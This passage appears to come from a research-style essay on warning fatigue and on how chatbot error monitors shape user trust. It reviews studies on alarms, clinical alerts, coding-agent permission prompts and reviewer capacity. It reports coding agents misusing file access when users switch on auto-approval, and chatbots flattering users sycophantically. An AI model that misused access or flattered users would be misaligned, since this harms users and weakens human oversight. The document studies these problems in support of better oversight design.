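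Habituation may explain only part of the decline. Almost two-thirds of the screens listed only harmless permissions, and students who accepted a risky app suffered no consequences, so they may also have learned that the screens rarely mattered. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Such learning can't explain the gap between the groups, since both had the same experience, but it may explain why the students with varied screens also became less careful. The experiment used 16 designs and switched to a new set of four every four days, so a chatbot that did the same would run out of new designs within weeks.

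Changing the words in a familiar box may not be enough to make people pay attention again. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A monitor's notes differ each time, but the tenant may still dismiss the note about the lease's end date unread if it comes in the same box as twenty earlier notes about typos.

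### Learning that most warnings are false

People can also notice a warning and ignore it because earlier ones were false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called this the false-alarm effect and studied it in a series of experiments published in 1984. In the simplest design, Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then announced another. The second announcement frightened them less. Later experiments also gave volunteers tasks and ways to protect themselves.

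This kind of research measured fear physiologically. In an earlier study, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock* (1971), Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable shock and judged their fear by their heart rates. A tenant using a chatbot is unlikely to feel much fear at a coloured underline, so experiments that count responses are more relevant here.

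In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

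If people can't tell which alarms are true, they lose much of the warnings' value by matching the share they check to the share that are true. Suppose the tenant gets four flags, one of which points to a €200 error, and each needless check costs €2. Checking all four gains €194, while checking one at random gains €48.50 on average. If a flag is worth checking at all, the tenant does best to check every one.

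Matching also makes a monitor less useful as the chatbot improves. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the monitor's precision fell from 49% to 15% as the share of wrong answers fell from 5% to 1%. Users who match would act on about 219 of the 500 errors (44%) in the first case and 14 of the 100 (14%) in the second, although the monitor detects 90% of the errors in both.

Real users may do better than this because they can inspect a flag before deciding whether to act. The tenant can compare a date with a clause in seconds, and people may be willing to make such a quick check even when most flags are false. Once the tenant stops checking, however, disbelief is hard to reverse, because someone who dismisses every flag unread never finds out which ones were right.

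### Too many warnings at once

Hospitals have the longest records of people ignoring software warnings. According to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and others, clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of these overrides are justified. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. The override rate therefore doesn't show how often clinicians dismiss alerts because of fatigue.

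Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from habituation. They examined the records of 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received 326,000 drug alerts and about 1.3 million reminders recommending care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

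For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, even after the researchers accounted for how many illnesses their patients had. How busy clinicians were overall, measured by patients seen or visits per year, made no detectable difference to how many reminders they accepted.

If every additional reminder per visit cut the acceptance rate by 30%, adding reminders would eventually reduce the total number accepted. With n reminders per visit, the number accepted would be proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.70 for one reminder, 0.98 for two, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. The total would start to fall beyond about three reminders per visit, and the typical clinician received 3.2. This is a rough extrapolation from differences between clinicians, since nobody varied the number of reminders experimentally.

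Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose, by 10% for every five percentage points. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts had already gone to the same clinician about the same patient within the year. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of habituation. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. They may have been habituated to new reminders in the familiar format from the first day, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments by Vance and colleagues. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study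 in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Poor timing probably lowered acceptance too. Most of the reminders appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record to do something else.

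### Permission prompts in coding agents

The best recent evidence of warning fatigue with AI comes from coding agents, many of which ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 deployed agent systems ask for approval while they work. A single programming task can trigger dozens of these prompts.

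A permission prompt appears because an action is of a certain type, such as deleting a file, whereas an error warning appears because a monitor has found evidence of a mistake. The right answer to a prompt is usually yes, and the agent waits until the user gives it. Prompts therefore put more pressure on people to agree without thinking than error flags do, since users can ignore a flag and keep reading. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly approve 93% of its prompts, but this doesn't prove fatigue because it doesn't show how many they should have refused.

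Between June and August 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that there were too many requests to go through and that, once they all looked similar, "I stopped caring".

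People still distinguished between prompts, however. Seventy-seven per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Some of the decline may be reasonable, since 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Because the answers are self-reported, they can't be used to separate justified trust from fatigue, and they probably understate how often people click without reading.

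Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. The same caution applies to a monitor that learns from users' dismissals. If the tenant dismisses ten flags in a row, the flags may have been useless, or the tenant may have been in a hurry. A monitor that treats dismissals as evidence of useless flags will stop raising them in either case.

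*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how fatigue can contribute to damage. It analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that misused, or could be made to misuse, their access to files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which the researchers attribute to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was agreeing to. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

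We can't tell from the reports how often this happens, because they cover only cases that someone noticed and published. Tiredness doesn't explain every automatic approval, since some users may have wanted speed from the start. Mistakes by the model and weaknesses in the software around it also contributed to more of the reported cases than the user's review did. But switching prompts off is worse than reading them carelessly, because even an alarming request then goes through unseen. Likewise, a tenant who turns off a monitor because of its weak flags will also miss the strong ones.

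Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them as prompts, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

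### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each review makes the next one less careful, asking about everything can let more errors through than asking about fewer things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, demonstrates this with a simulated reviewer. A language model gives each of 125 proposed agent actions a risk score. The agent asks the reviewer about every action that reaches a chosen score and carries out the rest. The probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action depends on how many reviews have gone before:

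r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through because the agent doesn't ask or because a tired reviewer approves them. Asking more often reduces the first problem but makes the second worse. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through when the agent asked at the best rate and when it asked about everything.

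| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula also shows when one more question does harm. Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 and the agent is about to ask the 40th question, when reliability is 70%. If the action is dangerous with probability p, asking about it stops 0.7p dangerous actions on average. But it also pushes each later review back by one place, which lowers that review's reliability by two percentage points until the floor is reached. If 14 of the next 24 actions for review are dangerous, the reviewer will miss 14 × 0.02 = 0.28 more of them on average. So the question is worth asking only if p is above 0.28/0.7, or 40%, even though a missed danger may be far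 worse than an interruption.

Turan simulated the reviewer with an assumed fatigue curve and states that the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer never recovers, although Vance and colleagues found that real people partly recover overnight. Turan also labeled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, a far larger share than ordinary work would contain. The percentages therefore don't show how often a real agent should ask. The figures from Ancker and colleagues are weak evidence that the general pattern also occurs with real people, but a designer would have to measure where the peak lies.

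### Matching the remedy to the cause

Before choosing a remedy, a company can use its records to find out why users respond to fewer warnings. If responses fall as the total number of warnings a user has seen rises, habituation is the likely cause. If they fall as false alarms accumulate, users have probably learned not to believe the warnings. If they fall with the number of warnings in the current session and recover in the next, users are overloaded. These counts tend to rise together, so the company may have to vary them deliberately to separate the causes. The table shows what each remedy should do in principle.

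| Remedy | Habituation | Learned disbelief | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, more precise warnings | Slows it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Tiers by severity | Slows it for the rarer, stronger warnings | Confines most of it to the weaker ones | Helps people choose what to check |
| Suppressing repeats | Slows it | Stops one false alarm from counting several times | Reduces it |
| Varied appearance | Slows it | No effect | No effect |
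| A limit per session | Slows it | Helps only if the least reliable warnings go first | Reduces it |

**More precise warnings** address all three causes, but the evidence from hospitals is modest. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts, after which the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. Part of that drop would have happened even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts, because removing alerts that everyone ignores lowers the override rate.

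Raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more errors, but people may still catch more errors in total if they respond to warnings at a rate that matches their reliability. In the earlier example, the monitor raised 925 flags. Of the 350 strong flags, 86% were correct, compared with 26% of the 575 weak ones. The table applies matching to these flags, assuming that users can't otherwise tell right flags from wrong ones.

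| What users see | Errors they act on | Needless checks |
|---|---|---|
| All flags, looking alike | 219 | 231 |
| Strong flags only | 257 | 43 |
| Both kinds, looking different | 296 | 154 |

Hiding the weak flags conceals 150 real errors, yet users act on 38 more errors than before because they believe the remaining flags. Showing both kinds of flag with different markings catches the most errors but also leads to more needless checks.

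This arithmetic does not account for the possibility that people will ignore the lower tier entirely. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded security analysts skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign. A serious attack with a low score then goes unexamined. The tier, like the threshold, should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do as well as on the monitor's confidence.

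**Suppressing repeats** looks like the safest remedy for clinical alerts, because clinicians almost never accept a drug alert they have already overridden. In the tenant's answer, the wrong date affects the explanation, the rent, the letter and the removal van. Flagging all four would make one mistake look like four, or produce four false alarms if the monitor were wrong. The monitor can avoid this by flagging only the date and listing what depends on it.

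However, a dismissal early in the answer shouldn't permanently stop the monitor from repeating a flag. The tenant may have dismissed it because the date didn't matter yet, and one reminder before they send the letter lets them reconsider. Repeats are also more useful after an accepted warning. Clinicians who accepted a reminder the first time accepted about 48% of its repeats.

**Varied appearance** has the strongest experimental support, but only against habituation. If half of a monitor's flags are false, a more noticeable design makes the tenant notice more false alarms, and they may stop believing the flags sooner. Varying the appearance can also make tiers of flags harder to tell apart. If red means a strong flag, the service can't use red at random to attract attention, but it could vary the position, symbol or movement instead.

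**A limit per session** follows the logic of Turan's model, which treats attention as a budget. If the monitor showed flags in order of appearance, three typos at the top of the answer could use up the limit before the wrong date appears. It can instead rank flags by the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. At 60% certainty, the end date scores €120, the removal van €24 and a typo €0.60. Flags beyond the limit can go in a list that the tenant may open or ignore. The right limit for a chatbot is unknown, and a fixed one would be dangerous in an answer with many serious errors, where one warning about the whole answer would be better than three about its parts.

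Organisations can also change how people work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends training people to recognise signs of fatigue, rotating those who supervise agents, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Some hospitals require a reason for overriding a serious alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of such measures, notes that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible, along with tiered alerts and software that learns which alerts to suppress. A tenant alone with a chatbot has no colleague to take over, and having to give a reason would make every false alarm more burdensome.

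The number of prompts from an agent can fall much further if the user can undo its actions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user approves them together at the end. During the work, it prompts the user only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself, and in the other three the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. A single final review is easier to take seriously than a hundred prompts, although users might skim a long list of changes. The approach also can't replace a warning before an irreversible action, such as revealing a password or sending the tenant's letter to the landlord.

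## How warnings, and their absence, change trust

A flag on the lease's end date can change how much the tenant trusts both the chatbot that wrote the date and the monitor that flagged it. If the flag is right, the tenant has reason to trust the monitor more and the chatbot less, and a false alarm has the opposite effect. Many users won't know that the chatbot and the monitor are separate programs, so they may blame one for the other's mistakes.

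Researchers usually treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Compliance with warnings and reliance on silence are behaviours, and they don't always follow from that attitude. For example, the tenant may distrust the chatbot and still send the letter it wrote.

| Trust in | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
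| The chatbot's answer | The tenant discards a correct summary of the clause because a flag appeared elsewhere | The tenant accepts 30 April because the answer reads well |
| The monitor's flags | The tenant ignores a correct flag on the date | The tenant changes a correct date because of a false alarm |
| The monitor's silence | The tenant rechecks every line, so the monitor saves no work | The tenant posts the letter because no flag appeared |

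### False alarms and misses

By Meyer's analysis, a rational user would judge flags and silences separately, with more doubt about the next flag after a false alarm and about the next silence after a miss. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether people do this.

In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. Each of the other three had a different alarm:

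| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 |

Both faulty alarms were right 60% of the time, and the researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms could therefore safely ignore the gauge when the alarm was silent, while those whose alarm was prone to misses could safely believe it whenever it sounded.

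The students with the miss-prone alarm behaved much as Meyer's analysis predicts. They responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). They also kept watching the gauge when the alarm was silent and overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, but this left them less attention for the joystick.

False alarms harmed performance more broadly. Students who heard many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, and they still went along with 35% of the false ones. They also followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. The alarm never missed a failure, but they apparently kept checking the gauge. Overall, they were worse at detecting failures than students who had no alarm.

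Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole system because people notice them at once, while a miss may pass unnoticed. The sound may also have distracted the students, since the false-alarm-prone group heard 72 alarms and the miss-prone group heard eight. Each group had only eight students. Later experiments also found that false alarms make people rely less on silence, but they disagree about whether misses reduce compliance with alarms.

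Misses are even harder to notice in a chat than in the experiment, where the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had responded correctly. The tenant gets no such signal and may learn of a missed error only when the landlord rejects the letter. A monitor that warns too rarely can therefore keep its users' trust longer than one that warns too often, even if it does them more harm.

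### When a monitor is worse than none

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid has to be to help. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. They kept depending on poor aids they could have ignored, especially when they were busy.

The 70% figure does not transfer well to chatbots, because reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly, which depends heavily on the base rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, the monitor raised 475 false alarms and missed 50 errors, so it judged about 94.8% of the answers correctly. A monitor that never goes off would catch no errors, yet it would judge about 95% of the answers correctly, which is also far above 70%.

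A single reliability figure also doesn't show the balance between false alarms and misses. Dixon and colleagues tested two faulty alarms that were equally reliable, but only the one prone to false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than having no alarm did.

The tasks differ too. Many of the older experiments gave people two things to do at once, so they had little time to check the aid. The tenant can stop and reread the clause, which should make a poor monitor easier to ignore. But reading a gauge takes a second or two, while the user may be unable to check a chain of reasoning at all. The point at which a monitor starts to do harm could therefore be above or below 70%.

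### False alarms that make sense

People are more forgiving of a needless alarm if they can see what caused it. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) distinguished two kinds of needless alarm in a driving simulator. False alarms sounded at seemingly random moments, while unnecessary alarms sounded when something visible happened that turned out to need no response, such as a vehicle drifting into the driver's lane and moving back.

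Sixty-four people drove for about 27 minutes and faced five dangerous situations and 12 harmless ones. A quarter had no warning system, and another quarter had one that sounded only for the five dangers. The other half heard 17 alarms, of which only five (29%) signaled a real danger. The 12 needless alarms were false for half of these drivers and unnecessary for the rest.

| Warning system | Trust afterwards (1–5) |
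|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.3 |
| With unnecessary alarms | 3.8 |
| With false alarms | 2.5 |

Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. Part of that gap comes from the traffic, since some drivers braked in the same situations without an alarm. The later dangers allow a fairer comparison because all three systems warned of them correctly. When the danger developed gradually, drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had heard false alarms slowed down less and swerved more. In the one sudden emergency, the groups did not differ detectably, and collisions were too rare to compare.

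A monitor can make some of its false alarms understandable by giving its reason. Suppose the chatbot had correctly written 31 May, and the monitor flagged the date because two months from 10 March is 10 May. A tenant who sees that reason can tell that the monitor overlooked the rule about the last day of the month, whereas an underline with no explanation would look random.

The drivers gave their highest rating to a system whose alarms were mostly needless, although Lees and Lee don't report that the difference between 3.8 and 3.3 was significant. Similarly, a monitor that always has a plausible reason for its warnings could earn more trust than its precision justifies.

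The harm from a false alarm also depends on when it happens and how serious it looks. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified as harmful or harmless. Participants imagined they were either checking for military threats or protecting children on social media. For most participants, the AI wrongly marked one harmless image as dangerous. This mistake was either minor or severe, and came first, last or somewhere in between.

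Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. Comparisons between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, and the interaction between timing and severity weakened when the researchers left out people who had seen no mistake (p = 0.08). People rated their trust immediately after the last image, so the effect of a late mistake might fade. If it doesn't, a false alarm on the last line of the tenant's letter would lower trust more than an equally wrong one in the opening paragraph.

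### Why unmarked text looks verified

Once some text carries a warning, the rest starts to look as if it has passed a test. How far the tenant should believe that depends on how many errors the monitor catches. Let π again be the base rate, h the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, and f the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. The probability that an unflagged answer is wrong is then:

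P(wrong | no flag) = π(1 − h) / [π(1 − h) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The monitor in the earlier example flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, so the absence of a warning lowers the risk that an answer is wrong from 5% to 0.6%. If the monitor caught only 30% of errors, roughly the share of fabrications that Itkin's detectors caught, the risk would fall only to 3.7%, but the user would see the same screen without a warning.

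A weak monitor can do harm if people check less because of it. Suppose the tenant would catch 40% of a chatbot's errors alone. The monitor flags 30% of the errors, and the tenant corrects nine out of ten of those, which is 27% of all errors. To do as well as before, the tenant still has to catch about 19% of the unflagged errors, just under half the original rate. If seeing no warnings makes the tenant catch fewer than that, the monitor has made things worse.

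Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005), in *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*, had people proofread a business letter with or without a spell-checker's markings. With the markings on, people overlooked more of the errors that the software had failed to mark. The markings could do the most harm to people with strong verbal skills, who would have found more errors unaided.

Some studies of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms found that radiologists detected more cancers with it, others found little effect, and a few found that readers became worse at detecting cancers it had not marked. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance of this kind as a recognised problem in many uses of computerised decision support.

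In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) measured how putting warnings on some false news headlines affects the false headlines left unmarked. In one experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headline had a label, they considered sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, they considered sharing 16.1% of those with the warning and 36.2% of those without it. People had apparently taken the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

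That effect disappeared when some true headlines also carried labels marking them as true. It was then clearer that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines. A monitor could use the same three states, marking the notice clause as checked, the end date as doubtful and the advice about removal vans as unchecked.

A system should not label text "checked" just because the monitor raised no alarm. If the monitor catches 30% of errors and the system labels everything the monitor passes, the labelled text would still be wrong 3.7% of the time. The label is safer on a specific detail that a program has confirmed, such as a date recalculated from the contract.

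### Questions that discourage checking

A chatbot's question can also make part of an answer look settled. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a choice the person had not yet made. For half the participants, the assistant asked about two of those choices before answering.

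In one case the person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, and its answer took their reply into account. But in the faulty version, it recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke one requirement in this way.

| | No questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
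| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Errors reported | 38% | 30% |

The difference in reported errors could be due to chance. But within the group that answered questions, people reported 23% of the errors in parts the assistant had asked about and 37% of the errors elsewhere. The 37% is almost the same as the rate for people who had answered no questions, so the loss of vigilance was concentrated in the parts the assistant had asked about.

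Ratings of trust in the assistant did not change detectably, but people felt that it understood their needs better and felt less need to double-check its answers. Zheng and colleagues can't say whether the exchange or the personalised answer caused this, because the two always came together. A company that measured only trust would have missed these changes.

Clarifying questions can therefore make users too trusting. If the chatbot asks when the tenant will hand in the letter and then begins its answer with the tenant's date, 10 March, the tenant may take the end date that follows as settled too. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should check most carefully the parts of an answer that draw on the user's replies. It could also ask the user afterwards to compare the result with a particular requirement.

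### Hiding doubtful text, or explaining it

A service can remove a doubtful claim instead of warning about it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested both options on 148 IBM employees, who read AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was true and could open the Wikipedia page to check.

| How the biography treated doubtful facts | Trust (1–5) | Correct judgements |
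|---|---|---|
| Left them unmarked | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted them | 3.23 | 66% |
| Highlighted the reliable facts instead | 3.31 | 78% |
| Removed them, leaving "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Replaced them with vaguer wording | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing or blurring the doubtful facts raised trust and led to better judgements than highlighting them. The rise in trust was justified because the text had become more accurate. However, people had labelled the facts by hand and the researchers corrected the vague versions, so the experiment shows what happens with a nearly perfect monitor. The task also favoured removing and blurring, because readers in those groups had never seen the AI assert the test statement when it was false.

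With a real monitor, the cleaned text would still contain errors and would no longer show where the doubts were. If a biography had 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, the monitor might remove 72% of the wrong facts and 10% of the right ones, the rates at which Obeso and colleagues' best probe flagged invented and real names and other entities. About 21 facts would remain, and four of them, or one in five, would be wrong. That is much better than before, but a reader who assumes the cleaned text has been verified could have more misplaced trust than one who saw the marks.

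Showing the AI's reasoning is the opposite approach. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong, and each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
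|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support that for wrong answers, which people accepted equally often whether or not they saw the full reasoning. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Only the two-sided argument and the summary raised acceptance of right answers while lowering it for wrong ones, and the two-sided argument had the larger effect on both. The groups were small, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

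People's opinions of the explanations were a poor indicator of whether the explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of cases. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted more of the answers than when they found it unhelpful (87% versus 36%) but judged fewer correctly (56% versus 67%).

A two-sided note would show the tenant the case for 30 April beside the case for 31 May. If the monitor were wrong, the note would do less damage than a one-sided objection, because the tenant could still see the argument for the original date.

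### Lower trust with the same influence

A warning can make people think less of an AI without making them less likely to follow it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that they had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified.

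One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat: a label identifying the chatbot as AI, that label plus a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, or both of these plus a warning that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being. The AI label alone had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects of the other two banners as d, the difference from the unlabelled group divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

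| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first four effects were statistically significant and the last two were not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering AI but don't reliably reduce its influence. They suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change.

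The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The uncertainty around the effect on that belief extends to about −0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. For the longer warning, it does rule out such a benefit to people's intention to repair the relationship.

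These banners were standing disclaimers that never pointed to a particular flattering sentence, whereas a flag on the date 30 April gives the tenant something definite to check. The banners also concerned people's views of their own conduct, which may be harder to correct than a date. Still, a company that tested such a banner by asking users how much they trusted the chatbot would have concluded that it worked.

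### Judging a monitor by people's decisions

When users' trust and decisions move in different directions, a designer should go by the decisions, because trust responds to too many things besides accuracy. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people chose the more trustworthy of two answers, then chose again after seeing an explanation. Their choices did not always match the answers' quality. Naming a source raised trust most on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources on subjective ones.

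The costs that set the threshold can also be used to compare designs. With b as the cost of accepting a wrong answer and c as the cost of needlessly rejecting a right one, the designer should choose the version with the lowest total:

Loss = b · (wrong answers accepted) + c · (right answers rejected)

Whether a two-sided explanation is worthwhile depends partly on how often the model is wrong. In Palod and colleagues' test, where half of the answers were wrong, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.1 percentage points and of right answers by 7.3, compared with showing the model's full reasoning. At that error rate, the two-sided version is better if a wrong acceptance costs slightly more than a needless rejection. If only 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would prevent about 3.6 wrong acceptances and cause about 69 needless rejections, so it would be worthwhile only if b were at least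 20 times c. The earlier figures for the lease's end date, €200 and €2, easily meet that condition. The sample is too small to settle which explanation is better, but a designer can make the same calculation with more data.

Averages can also hide opposite needs among users. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and let them search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. A design that raises trust may save the first group unnecessary work but lead the second to accept more wrong answers, so a company should look at the results for each group.

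The company can measure people's decisions only if it knows which answers are wrong. It can plant errors in test conversations, have the monitor flag only some of them, and count how many errors people catch with the monitor on and with it off. The unflagged errors matter most, because if people catch fewer of them with the monitor on, the flags have made the rest of the text look safer than it is. This harm can outweigh the flags' benefit, and ordinary usage data won't reveal it because people don't report errors they don't notice.

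Trust still matters insofar as people need it to keep using the monitor, and a designer can earn it by raising fewer false alarms and giving clearer reasons for the ones that remain. But some methods raise trust without improving the monitor. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could arrange an AI's output to end on a success, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warmer style made people agree more often with wrong answers. A monitor that used such methods would get better ratings, but its users would still send out the same wrong dates.
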